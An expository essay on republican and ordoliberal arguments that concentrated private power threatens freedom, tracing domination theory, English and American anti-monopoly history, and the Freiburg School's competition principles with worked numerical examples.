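# Ordoliberal and republican arguments that concentrated private power threatens freedom

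## What it means to say that private power threatens freedom

Private power is the ability of a firm, an owner or an association to make decisions for other people that those people cannot control. Landlords, employers, banks, trade associations and online platforms all have some of it. Writers in several traditions of political philosophy, law and economics argue that large concentrations of this power threaten freedom, even when the powerful firm does not raise prices. Republican philosophers, who draw on the Roman republic and have no tie to the American party, base this argument on a theory of what freedom is. The ordoliberals, a German liberal school formed at Freiburg in the 1930s, wanted the state to set the rules for competition and protect it, partly because they saw concentrated private power as a threat to freedom. In the United States, the neo-Brandeisians, scholars and officials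 active since about 2017, have revived the view that antitrust law (the law against monopolies and restraints on competition) should limit private power as such. Their main opponents hold that antitrust should deal only with harm to consumers.

Whether a firm that overcharges nobody can still make people less free depends on how one defines freedom.

### Interference and domination

The more familiar view is that a person is free to the extent that nobody obstructs or coerces her. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in a 1958 essay, and a plainer name for it is freedom as non-interference. He contrasted it with a "positive" liberty of self-mastery, which he thought dictators had distorted to justify coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) recounts.

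Republicans test the view that freedom is non-interference on the case of slaves with a kindly master. The master has a legal right to treat them as he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone, so on this view they have a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* draws out two further consequences that are even harder to accept: these slaves are freer than a cruel master's slaves, and a slave who learns over the years to read his master's moods and stay on his good side becomes freer as he gets better at it.

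The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who led the modern revival of republican thought, conclude that the definition is wrong. They argue that the slave is unfree because he has a master, whatever the master does. On this view, freedom is non-domination, and domination is subjection to another's capacity to interfere in one's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not the other uses it. Berlin had pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will, so a person who walks through one can do what she wants only because the doorkeeper lets her.

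Slavery is the extreme case of private power threatening freedom. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Pettit and Mantzavinos 2021), a conversation that Mantzavinos composed and Pettit approved, uses the milder case of Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and denies her almost nothing, but nineteenth-century law gives him enormous power over what she may do.

Interference can also occur without domination. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. When he refuses her the keys, he interferes with her, but he does not dominate her because he is following her own instructions. Republicans say something similar about laws when citizens share equal control over how they are made. A law that restrains a powerful firm is itself an interference, but on the republican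 view it need not dominate anyone. On Berlin's view, it takes away some freedom but may make up for the loss by preventing worse interference, as Goldwater (2020) points out in *Freedom and Actual Interference*.

### When one party dominates another

Much later work starts from the definition of domination in Pettit's *Freedom as Antipower* (1996). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The article, also published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), explains each part of the definition, and these explanations determine how far it applies to economic life.

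Pettit defines interference as a more or less intentional worsening of someone's choices by force, threat or manipulation. Accidents do not count, and neither do bribes or rewards. Whether an act worsens a choice depends on the context, so a refusal to deal can be interference. His example is a pharmacist who, without good reason, refuses to sell a medicine that a patient urgently needs, or will sell it only on extortionate terms. Interference need not be wrong. A trader who deliberately undercuts a rival to take his customers interferes with him, even where everybody accepts the practice as fair business.

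The capacity has to be ready for use. People who could interfere only if they first organised themselves have what Pettit calls virtual domination, not actual domination. "With impunity" means that the interfering party faces no penalty, owes no explanation and gives up no benefit. "At will" means that it can act on a whim, without waiting for an event that would justify the act. Power that meets both conditions completely is rare outside slavery and despotism. But Pettit finds a good deal of it in societies that otherwise live under law, and one of his examples is the employer who can fire people whenever he likes. Money can confer such power, and so can being the only doctor in the district. Because the definition speaks of "certain choices", an employer may dominate a worker on the job and nowhere else.

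Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes another version of the definition, in which the capacity is one to interfere "on an arbitrary basis". "Arbitrary" can mislead, since arbitrary power can be quite predictable, and Pettit later preferred "uncontrolled", meaning that power dominates when the people subject to it do not control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clearer word for the same idea. Arnold and Harris (2017) argue in *What is arbitrary power?* that the idea itself changed. They find a different and, in their view, better test in Pettit's early work, which is whether anything forces the powerful to track the interests of the people subject to their power.

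Frank Lovett's account of domination is the easiest to apply to markets. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), he argues that a person is dominated to the extent that she depends on a relationship in which another party has power over her and can use it arbitrarily. Her dependence is measured by what she would lose by leaving for the next best partner. He counts power as arbitrary when no effective and publicly known rules constrain it. Lovett at first required the other party to be the stronger one, but he has since dropped this requirement, persuaded by the case of two equally good gunslingers, each of whom can kill the other.

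### A marketplace that charges at cost

In antitrust, a monopoly is a firm that is the only seller in its market, and a cartel is an agreement among independent firms to limit competition between them. A cartel can turn what Pettit calls virtual domination into real domination, because a dozen wholesalers who have agreed to boycott a shop can act together in a way that unconnected wholesalers cannot. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or other terms worse than competition would allow without losing its trading partners. Economists often gauge it by the price-cost margin, (p − c)/p, where p is the price and c is the cost of supplying one more unit. Strong competition pushes p down towards c, and the margin towards zero. The consumer welfare standard is the rule that antitrust should condemn only conduct that harms consumers, chiefly through price, output or quality. Its Chicago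 defenders valued it because it gave courts something to measure.

Suppose there is only one online marketplace for household goods. It charges sellers 5 dollars an order, which just covers its cost. The sellers compete hard with one another, and no buyer pays too much. But the marketplace may remove any seller at any time without giving a reason. One seller, a lamp maker, ships 40,000 orders a year and earns 10 dollars on each before the fee, or 200,000 dollars a year after it. She would earn 40,000 dollars a year through her own website, so her exit cost is 160,000 dollars a year.

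The marketplace passes a price test. It could not lower the fee without making a loss, and if it removes the lamp maker, buyers can get equally good and cheap lamps elsewhere. A careful defender of the consumer welfare standard would add that the marketplace could charge more if it wished, since market power is also a capacity that may go unused. The defender would also object if removals became so common that buyers lost variety or quality. But conduct violates the standard only if it is harmful, and the marketplace has done nothing harmful so far.

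On Pettit's definition, though, the marketplace dominates the lamp maker. Removal would cost her four fifths of her income, and is more like the pharmacist's refusal than ordinary bad luck. Nobody can demand that the marketplace give a reason for removing her or penalize it for doing so. Its power extends to many of her choices, such as what she makes, whether she also sells elsewhere, and whether she complains publicly about the marketplace.

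The low fee does not reduce the marketplace's power over her, and in one respect increases it. If the marketplace charged 7 dollars, its margin would be about 29 per cent, her profit would fall to 120,000 dollars, and her exit cost would fall to 80,000. She would be poorer but would have half as much to lose by leaving. The marketplace would also forgo 2 dollars on every order that left with her. When it charges at cost, it forgoes nothing, which is what impunity in Pettit's sense requires.

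Republicans disagree about what would end the domination. They hold that a promise of good behaviour from the owner would not, because self-restraint leaves the owner's capacity to interfere unchanged. Suppose instead that the marketplace publishes a rule that it will remove any seller whose product it starts to make itself, and that independent arbitrators apply the rule strictly. By Lovett's 2010 test, the marketplace's power would no longer be arbitrary, however harsh the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he accepted the same conclusion about apartheid if its officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though such a regime would remain oppressive for other reasons. By Pettit's later test, the domination would continue because the sellers have no control over the rule. A second marketplace would make it easier for sellers to leave, but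 whether competition ends domination is a separate dispute.

### Is domination only a high probability of interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend negative liberty and think it can explain everything republicans have pointed to. (Carter co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry on liberty, so its account of the dispute comes from a party to it.) They argue that a person's freedom depends on which combinations of acts are open to her, not only on which single acts are. A slave who escapes the whip by bowing may be able to speak his mind or to stay unhurt, but he cannot do both. They add that how free someone is now depends on how likely others are to stop her later. Shnayderman (2012), in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, identifies this as the claim on which their criticism mainly relies. People under arbitrary power are more likely to face interference than they otherwise would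 be, and Carter and Kramer think this is enough to explain the fear and sense of exposure that republicans describe.

The lamp maker can be less free on the negative view as well, even though nobody has interfered with her. If the marketplace removes one seller in a thousand each year without cause, her expected loss is 160 dollars, which looks trivial. But the rate may be low only because sellers are careful. If nine in ten of those who publicly criticise the marketplace lose their place, she has little chance of both criticising it and staying, and this reduces her freedom.

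Pettit answers that probability is the wrong measure of freedom. Interference becomes less likely if a master's character improves or if his power over others is reduced, but Pettit argues that only the second makes anyone free. Taken strictly, this view would require interference to be impossible, so the mere possibility of being stabbed would make everyone unfree to walk down the street. Pettit and Skinner therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. Critics ask how often offenders must face prosecution before impunity ends, and any figure would make freedom depend on probability again.

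Ingham and Lovett proposed a way round this in 2019, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports along with objections to it. On their account, a possible abuse is ignorable if nobody would behave differently on learning for certain that the person able to commit it never would. Where custom lets husbands coerce their wives, people who learned that one husband was benevolent would treat his wife differently, and someone might offer her a job. Her husband therefore dominates her even if he is benevolent. In San Francisco, people would not act differently on learning this, so the possible abuse is ignorable. Jafarov and Huseynli replied in 2022 that a danger everyone can safely ignore is just one with a low enough probability.

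Goldwater rejects a premise that both camps share, that a slave-owner could refrain from interfering with a slave. He argues that slavery interferes with the slave at every moment, just as prison walls confine a prisoner who sits still as much as one who pushes against them. One might say the same of a contract term that allows removal without cause, although this is much harder to argue when the seller signed the contract.

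According to the encyclopedia, it is still unsettled whether republican freedom is a separate concept. The two sides differ less on policy towards firms than the argument suggests, because both can object to power that people must placate. They disagree about an owner who would put up with any insult and never remove anyone. Under such an owner, the lamp maker has little to complain about on the probability view but still has a master on the republican view.

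### Three grounds for limiting private power

Domination is one reason to limit private power regardless of its effect on prices, and it is easily confused with two others. The first is that economic power can become political power, when a firm or its owner uses money, jobs or publicity to get the laws it wants. The second is that private parties can end up making rules that only public law should make. The marketplace's terms, for example, determine what sellers across a whole trade may offer, who pays for returns and how disputes end, though no legislature has voted on them.

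These concerns often coincide in one large firm, but they need not. A mine owner may dominate his workers but have no political influence in the capital. An investor with small holdings in hundreds of companies may dominate no trading partner but still fund many election campaigns. A cartel of small firms can write an industry's standard contract although none of its members is rich. The complaint about private rule-making holds even when the rules are good and the firm applies them evenly, which is when Lovett would see the least domination.

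The remedies differ too. A right to be given reasons and to appeal would help the lamp maker but would not reduce the owner's influence over legislators. Limits on lobbying would reduce that influence without helping the lamp maker. A statute on the terms of online trade would take the rule-making away from the marketplace but would not necessarily make the marketplace smaller.

Deutscher (2024), in *Republican Liberty as the Coupling between Competition and Democracy*, treats the political worry as part of the republican one. He argues that only non-domination explains why concentrated economic power undermines democracy, and that capture by special interests and the conventional idea of liberty do not. This claim is probably too strong. Someone with no interest in republican theory can still object when a company buys a law, because other citizens' votes then count for less.

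## Monopoly as arbitrary rule: English and American arguments before 1890

In the oldest form of the argument, private and political power were hard to tell apart because a monopoly was usually a grant from a ruler. The English Crown gave a courtier or company the sole right to make, import or sell some product, and anyone else who did so risked punishment. English and American writers attacked such grants for nearly three centuries. They complained about high prices, but many also treated monopoly as a kind of arbitrary rule.

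### Playing cards and the common law

In 1597 the House of Commons complained to Elizabeth I about her monopoly grants. According to the archive Primary Sources on Copyright, she asked members not to take away her prerogative, "the choicest flower in her garden", and promised to let the law test each grant. The next year she gave Edward Darcy, a groom of her Privy Chamber, a 21-year monopoly on playing cards in return for 100 marks a year. When a London haberdasher named Allen sold cards without permission, Darcy sued him.

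Edward Coke, who had argued for Darcy as Attorney-General, later reported the judgment against him in *The Case of Monopolies*. Darcy's lawyers said that cards were "things of vanity" that wasted servants' time, and that since the queen could suppress them altogether, she could also put one man in charge of them. The judges answered that making cards was honest labour, whatever one thought of playing with them, and that only Parliament could stop a man from following his trade.

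Coke's report lists three harms of every monopoly: the price rises, the quality falls, and craftsmen who used to support their families sink into idleness and beggary. A modern court could address the first two under the consumer welfare standard. The third harms people shut out of a trade, and Coke compares it to taking a man's millstone as security for a debt, which the Bible forbids because his livelihood depends on it. Coke also denies that conditions can make a monopoly safe, since the holder will still use it for private gain.

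One precedent in the report concerns a guild, the Merchant Taylors' company, which had ordered its members to send half their cloth to fellow members for finishing or pay ten shillings. The judges had struck the order down because every subject was free to choose his own clothworker. So by 1603 the common law already applied to rules that a private association made for its trade, although this association had its powers from a royal charter.

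James I kept using monopolies to raise money and reward followers (Paterson 2023), and one member of Parliament compared the holders to dogs. Parliament responded with the *Statute of Monopolies* (1623), which declared such grants void but made large exceptions. The first inventor of a new product could still have a monopoly for up to 14 years if it did not raise prices or hurt trade. Parliament also exempted its own grants, the City of London, the guilds and the merchant companies. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, the statute mostly restated what the courts had already decided and did not end the abuses at once.

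### The Levellers against the companies

The Levellers, a London movement that wanted a supreme, frequently elected Parliament and one law for all ranks, attacked these exceptions in the 1640s. In *A remonstrance of many thousand citizens* (1646), Overton and Walwyn told the House of Commons that the people had chosen it to free them from all arbitrary power, whoever held it. They called the oppressions of two merchant companies, the Turkey Company and the Adventurers' Company, "infringements of our native liberties", and complained that Parliament itself now licensed these companies. The judges in Darcy's case had left Parliament free to restrict a trade, but Overton and Walwyn did not accept that an elected house's approval made a company's power acceptable.

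John Lilburne, the best-known Leveller, took the same view of London's guilds and companies. Foxley, in *John Lilburne and the Citizenship of ‘Free-Born Englishmen’* (2004), shows how he played on two meanings of "freeman". In the City, a freeman was a member of a company, with a member's right to trade. Lilburne used the word for any Englishman. He also reprinted a petition complaining that charters for particular merchants "disfranchise" everyone else. He wrote that London's poor weavers were freemen in name but lived in "the miserablest slavery". The merchant Thomas Johnson warned on the title page of *A plea for free-mens liberties* (1646) that the Eastland merchants' monopoly would bring the nation to "ruine and vassalage".

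In the *Leveller petition* of 1648, thousands of Londoners asked Parliament to free all trade from monopolizing and engrossing "by Companies or otherwise". Engrossing meant buying up goods to control their resale, which a rich merchant could do without a charter. The petitioners also wanted monopolists to compensate their victims out of their own estates. They objected to privilege and to cornering markets but were willing to leave large fortunes alone, and they asked Parliament to bind itself and its successors never to abolish property or equalise men's estates.

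### Land, dependence and trade

James Harrington thought large fortunes were the problem, at least when they consisted of land. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), his portrait of a thinly disguised England, he argued that political power follows the distribution of property. A few lords who own most of the land will rule regardless of the constitution, but if ownership is spread widely, the people will rule, because "where there is equality of estates, there must be equality of power".

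He explained this through dependence. A lord's tenants and retainers needed his land to live, so he could call them out to fight. Harrington wrote that people fought in the Wars of the Roses only because they depended on their lords, since the quarrel did not otherwise concern them. A farmer who owned his plough and carried his own sword would use the sword to defend himself. Harrington therefore proposed an "agrarian law", a permanent limit on landed estates, so that no small group could own enough to overpower the rest. He thought money mattered much less than land, except in cities with little territory, so his theory was awkward to apply to an industrial economy.

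John Trenchard and Thomas Gordon combined the attack on privilege with the worry about wealth in *Cato's Letters*, newspaper essays they began in 1720 after a speculative boom in South Sea Company shares collapsed. They defined slavery as living "at the mere mercy of another", which is close to what republicans now call domination. Two of the letters, from 1722, deal with exclusive trading companies, one with the damage they do to trade and the other with their influence on government. American colonists widely read and reprinted *Cato's Letters*.

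Adam Smith had a different answer to the problem of the great landowner. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he explained why feudal lords had been able to defy kings and courts, and why they stopped. A lord who could buy little with his surplus crops used them to feed hundreds of retainers, who obeyed him because he fed them. Once merchants offered him luxuries, he spent his income on himself, dismissed the retainers and gave his tenants longer leases in exchange for higher rents. His spending still supported many people, but each tradesman now had hundreds of customers and did not depend on any one of them. In the terms used earlier for the lamp maker, the tradesman's exit cost had fallen. Smith concluded that the great landowners could no longer obstruct the courts.

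Deutscher, in *Competition and equality*, reads this as a republican case for markets and connects it with Smith's attack on exclusive privileges. Smith thought these privileges kept the poorest from work they could have done and violated the equal treatment a sovereign owes to all subjects. The reading is persuasive but incomplete, because Smith also noticed dependence that no privilege had created. In a dispute over wages, he wrote, an employer could often live for a year or two on his savings, while many workers could not last a week. Smith's tradesman was free because he had many customers, whereas a labourer usually had one employer.

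### From the tea ships to the Bank

By the time Smith published, the American colonists had already fought one monopoly. Teachout (2026), who advocates stronger antitrust law, tells the story in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*. The East India Company was deep in debt and had 17 million pounds of unsold tea in its London warehouses. Parliament rescued it with the Tea Act of 1773, which let it ship tea directly to America and sell through agents it chose, bypassing the colonial merchants. Colonists in Boston threw 342 chests of the tea into the harbour.

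The Tea Act probably made tea cheaper, since the company no longer had to pay duty in London on tea that it sent on to America, so there would have been little wrong with it judged by price alone. The colonists were also refusing to pay a tax on tea that Parliament had imposed without their consent, so Teachout's description of the protest as the anti-monopoly action that sparked the Revolution is too simple. But merchants did fear that the company could get the same favour for other goods, and pamphleteers pointed to its record of misrule in India.

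Several states wrote the objection into their constitutions. Maryland's declaration of rights of 1776 called monopolies "odious" and contrary to the spirit of a free government, and North Carolina adopted a similar clause that year. The federal Constitution had no such clause. Jefferson and Madison, in *Correspondence on a Bill of Rights*, discussed whether it should. Thomas Jefferson wrote from Paris in December 1787 that he missed a bill of rights, and his list of what it should contain put a "restriction against monopolies" next to freedom of religion and of the press. (Teachout says that the Constitutional Convention decided against such language, but the Convention had closed three months before he wrote.)

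James Madison agreed that monopolies were "among the greatest nuisances in Government", but he did not want to ban them all. Temporary ones encouraged authors and inventors, and the public could keep a right to buy them out at a price fixed in advance. He also thought that Americans had less to fear from them than most nations:

- A monopoly sacrifices the many to the few.
- Where the few govern, they will naturally make that sacrifice for their own benefit.
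- In America the many govern, so they are unlikely to do it to themselves.

His reasoning works only if monopolies come from governments. The modern editors of the letters think Jefferson, too, probably had in mind grants like the East India Company's charter, and may not have foreseen that a business could become a monopoly without one.

President Andrew Jackson thought that even an elected government could sacrifice the many to the few. The Second Bank of the United States was mostly in private hands, but it held the federal government's deposits, and its charter gave it privileges that no other bank had. When Congress voted to renew the charter in 1832, Jackson vetoed the bill. He wrote that the rich and powerful too often bent government to their own purposes, and warned against concentrating power in "a few men irresponsible to the people". Like the Leveller petitioners, he accepted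 that some people would always be richer than others, but he condemned laws that added exclusive privileges to the advantages the rich already had.

One remedy for complaints about privilege was to extend the privilege to everybody. A corporation lets investors own property and make contracts as a single legal person, and in the early United States forming one required its own act of a state legislature. Teachout counts about 319 corporations in 1800 and describes how often well-connected people obtained their charters corruptly. Under a general incorporation law, anyone who met fixed conditions could form a corporation by filing papers and paying a fee. New York passed the first such law in 1811, Connecticut followed in 1837, and by the 1860s nearly every state had one. Democratic reformers supported these laws because they ended favouritism, and investors supported them because they made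 companies easier to form.

### Who could be independent

The independent citizen in these arguments was usually a man who owned land or a workshop and headed a household. His wife and servants depended on him, as did the people he held as slaves in much of America. Jefferson and Jackson were both slaveholders. Teachout notes that some Southern states barred non-white people from using the new incorporation laws.

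In some cases the argument itself led to exclusion. If dependent people are at someone else's mercy, one can conclude that they should be freed or that they should not be trusted with power. The Levellers sometimes drew the second conclusion. Foxley shows that Lilburne used "free-born" to cover every Englishman, yet the draft constitution that the Leveller leaders published in 1649 denied the vote to servants and people living on alms. Jefferson's hopes depended on a different kind of exclusion. He told Madison that American governments would stay virtuous while the country was mainly agricultural, and that it would stay agricultural as long as it had "vacant lands". Indigenous peoples lived on those lands, and making new independent farmers meant taking their homes.

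The political theorist Alex Gourevitch discusses this problem in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), a history of nineteenth-century labour republicans. Earlier republicans had often assumed that free citizens needed slaves or servants to do their work. After emancipation, many Americans held that wage workers were free because they owned themselves and could choose their employer. The Knights of Labor, founded in 1869, disagreed, arguing that a worker without land or tools had to accept some employer's terms and then had to obey him all day. Modern theories of domination at work start from the same two points. George McNeill, a leader of the Knights, wrote of an "irresistible conflict" between the wage system and republican government.

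The Knights wanted workers to own their workplaces together, as cooperatives. On this view, independence no longer required each man to have his own farm or shop and other people to work in it. At their peak in 1886 the Knights had roughly 700,000 members, including women and many Black workers. In 1887 thousands of Louisiana sugar workers, most of them Black, went on strike with the Knights' support, and white vigilantes killed dozens of people in Thibodaux. But the Knights also campaigned to keep Chinese workers out of the country.

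The principle that no one should live at another person's mercy can apply to everyone. Under it, slavery and a husband's legal power over his wife are among the clearest wrongs, and the proprietor's own household violates it. The ideal of the independent proprietor is harder to defend, because not everyone can be the master of dependants. The Knights of Labor offered cooperatives as an alternative, but most of these soon failed, and the Knights did not show that the alternative would work on a large scale.

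### Monopolies without a grant

A few writers had always seen that control of a market could come from ownership alone. Deutscher points to Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), in which a small group of rich men own most of England's sheep. They have no royal grant, but they can hold back their wool until they get the price they want. More called this an oligopoly, but most later writers treated it as a side issue.

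After the Civil War, the main concern became monopoly that firms acquired without a government grant. Standard Oil, founded in 1870, was refining about nine tenths of the country's oil within roughly a decade. It had no exclusive right to refine oil, but it bought up rivals and used its size to get secret rebates from railroads. In Chicago, nine firms controlled the 14 elevators that stored the grain passing through the city, and they agreed on their charges each year. When Illinois capped those charges, the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), partly because the elevators had what amounted to a monopoly.

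Abolishing privilege could not solve this problem. General incorporation had opened the corporate form to everyone, including people who meant to combine whole industries. Some antimonopolists kept blaming privileges such as tariffs, patents and government land grants to railroads. Many railroads had indeed received enormous public help, but Standard Oil had never held an exclusive grant that a legislature could repeal. Those who still thought such power incompatible with freedom now had to ask the state to limit what firms could do with their own property and contracts, which Jackson's supporters would have distrusted.

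In 1890 Senator John Sherman of Ohio told the Senate that a nation which would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the production, transport and sale of the necessities of life.

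## The Freiburg School: competition law as part of the constitution

The Sherman Act of 1890 made agreements in restraint of trade a crime in the United States, but German courts were willing to enforce them. Wood-pulp makers in Saxony had agreed to sell only through a joint office to avoid undercutting one another. When one member sold pulp independently, the association sued him for the agreed penalty. He argued that the agreement was void because the Trade Code of 1869 let anyone carry on a trade. On 4 February 1897 the Imperial Court, Germany's highest civil court, decided for the cartel. It held that freedom of trade did not stop traders from limiting themselves by contract, and that producers facing ruinous prices could reasonably combine. A cartel would be void only if it aimed at an actual monopoly or at exploiting consumers.

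Cartels spread through German industry with the courts' help. The economist Ludwig Pohle observed in *Die Kartelle* that private economic forces had restricted freedom of trade in big industry far more than recent legislation had. A decree of 1923 let the government challenge abusive cartels, but *The „Consumer Choice“ Paradigm in German Ordoliberalism* (Behrens 2014) calls state control of cartels in this period a total failure.

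Franz Böhm, a lawyer who had worked at the Economics Ministry in Berlin, attacked the courts in his 1928 essay "The Problem of Private Power" for letting people use freedom of contract to abolish freedom. Vanberg (2007) sets out Böhm's reasoning in *Privatrechtsgesellschaft und ökonomische Theorie*. Private law treats people as equals, so one person can bind another only with the other's consent. The state can bind people who have not consented, but only through a law, which expresses the will of the general public. A cartel that can punish firms that never joined it has neither their consent nor such a law to justify its power over them.

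Böhm defined economic power as a worse supplier's ability to keep customers from accepting a better offer, or to punish them for accepting it. Using this ability is economic coercion. Taken literally, the definition is narrower than Pettit's idea of domination. The lamp maker's marketplace may have no better rival to suppress, so it might have no economic power in this sense, however much she depends on it.

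### The programme of 1936

At Freiburg, Böhm joined the economist Walter Eucken and another lawyer, Hans Großmann-Doerth. In their joint manifesto, "Our Task" (1936), they opposed Gustav von Schmoller's Historical School, which they thought had left German lawyers and economists without firm principles. They argued instead that every practical question of law and economic policy "must be keyed to the idea of the economic constitution" (quoted in Vanberg 2004, *The Freiburg School*).

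An economic constitution is the set of basic legal rules that determine what kind of economy a society has. Most of them are not in any document called a constitution. The manifesto includes bankruptcy law, labour law, family law and the law of obligations, and Eucken added informal conventions. He complained that governments handled these matters separately and so worked against themselves. In many countries, for example, company law encouraged industrial concentration while cartel policy discouraged it.

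Großmann-Doerth contributed a 1933 lecture objecting to what he called the self-made law of business. Firms and their associations wrote standard conditions of sale, some of which restrained competition, and the state let them adapt general private law to their own interests. Eucken shared this objection to private rule-making and later asked how far such rules had replaced statutes.

### Eucken's principles

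Eucken worked out what a competitive constitution should contain in *Principles of Economic Policy*, published in 1952, two years after his death. Its basic principle is a working price system under "complete competition", in which no buyer or seller is big enough to influence the price. Six other constitutive principles are supposed to bring this about:

- **Stable money.** Prices cannot guide production if inflation or deflation distorts them.
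- **Open markets.** Neither the state, through tariffs and licences, nor private groups, through boycotts and exclusive contracts, may keep newcomers out.
- **Private property.** It spreads economic decisions among many people, but Eucken thought it acceptable only under competition, because a monopolist's property gives him power over others.
- **Freedom of contract.** People may choose their partners and terms, but may not make contracts that restrict or eliminate this freedom for others or themselves.
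- **Liability.** Those who take the profits must also bear the losses, which makes them careful about what they buy and how large they grow.
- **Steady policy.** Firms invest for the long term only if they can expect the rules to last.

Even with all of these in place, Eucken expected some things to go wrong, so he added four regulating principles:

- **Monopoly control.** A public authority should break up avoidable monopolies and supervise the rest.
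- **Correction of incomes.** Markets respond to purchasing power, not need, so taxes should be progressive, though not so steep that they stop investment.
- **Correction of costs.** The state should step in when a firm's accounts leave out damage it does to others, for example by destroying forests or workers' health.
- **Correction of perverse supply.** If falling wages make poor people work longer hours, wages may fall further still, and a minimum wage can stop this.

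Eucken insisted that the constitutive principles work only together. Freedom of contract without open markets, for instance, protects whoever is already in the market.

### Why a cartel is a constitutional wrong

The ordoliberal argument against cartels starts with the rules of the market, before any question about prices. Every market has rules about property, contracts and debts, and different rules produce different economies. A society chooses these rules for everyone, either deliberately or by letting them develop. Böhm believed that Germany had made its choice when it introduced freedom of trade, which he called a comprehensive decision for an economy governed by competition.

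People may pursue their own interests within the rules, but they may not release themselves from the rules by private agreement, just as two football captains cannot drop the offside rule halfway through a league match. The pulp makers agreed not to compete for customers, yet they still relied on the law of property and contract and still expected their suppliers to compete for their orders. Böhm thought this was wrong whether or not the price of pulp rose, and that the court that enforced the agreement helped a few firms overrule a decision made for everyone.

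The ordoliberals also explained why people who benefit from competition keep trying to escape it. Vanberg compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. Suppose there are ten trades of equal size. A cartel in one trade earns each household in that trade 500 marks a year and costs every household in the country 80 marks in higher prices. If only one trade has a cartel, its households are each 420 marks better off. If all ten have cartels, each household gains 500 marks, pays 800, and ends up 300 marks worse off. But if one trade gave up its cartel while the others kept theirs, each of its households would lose another 420 marks. All ten trades would gain from a common ban if somebody enforced it.

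Böhm's account of the Trade Code is open to doubt as legal history. The code let anyone carry on a trade except where it provided otherwise. It did not clearly address private agreements, so the Imperial Court's reading was at least possible.

Vanberg discusses a more fundamental objection from the legal historian Knut Wolfgang Nörr. If economic freedom rests on a political decision, the state can withdraw it by another decision, and the individual no longer holds it in his own right. Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, a pupil of Böhm, conceded that this makes economic freedoms less absolute, but thought they gain a new legitimacy in return. Vanberg thinks that legitimacy comes from the agreement of the people who live under the rules, though he admits that citizens consent to a state much less freely than players consent to a game.

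The Nazi period showed why Nörr's objection matters. From 1933 the government could force firms into cartels. Hans Zacher notes in *Wirtschaftsordnung und Rechtsordnung*, a volume for Böhm's seventieth birthday edited by Coing, Kronstein and Mestmäcker (1965), that Böhm could not simply reject these compulsory cartels, since they were an alternative to private power. Böhm instead tried to save as much room for competition as politics allowed. The argument about contracting out does not work against a state that changes the rules itself, and in a planned economy it would even condemn people who traded privately. It therefore needs a separate argument that competition is the right rule to choose.

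### The private-law society

Böhm found part of that argument in the history of legal status. In feudal Europe, what people could do depended on the estate or guild they belonged to. They met as equals only in some areas of life, such as ordinary buying and selling, where they could bind each other solely by agreement. The reforms of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, above all the French Revolution, extended this relationship to society as a whole. Böhm called the result a private-law society, in which legal equals deal by contract and hold no privileges over one another. He wrote that even officials must leave their power in the cloakroom when they come to the market as buyers or sellers.

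The Levellers and Jackson had also asked for legal equality, and Böhm agreed with them that the state should never grant privileges. But he thought abolishing privileges once was not enough, because interest groups would keep trying to get them back. The ordoliberals called this danger refeudalisation. A trade can form a cartel, or ask the government for tariffs, subsidies, price supports or tax privileges. Böhm pointed out that asking the government is more attractive, because the group avoids the shame of cheating when the government makes the cheating official policy.

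Private and public power also reinforce each other. Eucken believed that many German cartels would disappear at once if the tariffs protecting them were removed, and that patent law had encouraged monopolies. A state that helps such groups grow comes to depend on them. The ordoliberals therefore wanted a state strong enough to refuse them, though this demand raises its own problems.

Böhm also chose competition because it reduces power. He called it "the most magnificent and most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history". A buyer with several good offers can leave a seller who treats her badly, and the seller loses money. She does not need to understand the seller's business, organise a protest or win a lawsuit. Adam Smith's tradesman had the same protection as a seller, because he depended on no single customer. Böhm considered this effect on power more important than the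 prosperity that competition brings.

### Better service and obstruction

Firms can also compete in ways that increase their power. The ordoliberals distinguished *Leistungswettbewerb* (competition by better service), in which a firm wins customers by improving its own offer, from *Behinderungswettbewerb* (competition by obstruction), in which it wins them by making rivals' offers worse or harder to accept. The lawyer Hans Carl Nipperdey had drawn this distinction in 1930, and Böhm made it central to his theory.

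Suppose an old mill sells wood pulp at 100 marks a ton, which just covers its costs. A new mill with better machines produces a ton for 90 marks and sells it for 95. It can supply only half of what the local paper makers need, so each of them moves half its orders there. The old mill loses half its sales and may have to close. Böhm would see nothing wrong with this, because the new mill won its customers with a better offer.

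Now suppose the old mill threatens to charge 115 marks a ton to any paper maker who also buys from the new mill. A paper maker who needs 100 tons currently pays 10,000 marks. If he splits his order equally, he will pay 4,750 marks to the new mill and 5,750 to the old, or 10,500 in all. He therefore stays with the old mill, and so does everyone else. The worse supplier keeps its customers by threatening to punish them for taking a better offer, which is what Böhm meant by coercion.

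A defender of the consumer welfare standard would also object to the surcharge, since paper makers lose the chance to buy cheaper pulp. But Böhm does not need to estimate how much they lose, because the threat itself breaks the rules.

Other cases are harder to classify. If the old mill cuts its price to 85 marks until the new one closes, it both makes a better offer and drives out a rival. According to Behrens, some followers of the school declared practices such as below-cost pricing by dominant firms unlawful in themselves, without enough economic reasoning, and so earned the school a reputation for formalism. The lawyer Fritz Rittner called competition by service a "chimera" and thought the comparison with sport misleading, because nobody can list in advance what counts as good performance in business. Vanberg replies that the idea only has to rule out certain methods. Rittner granted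 that it is useful for that, so the two disagree less than Rittner's language suggests.

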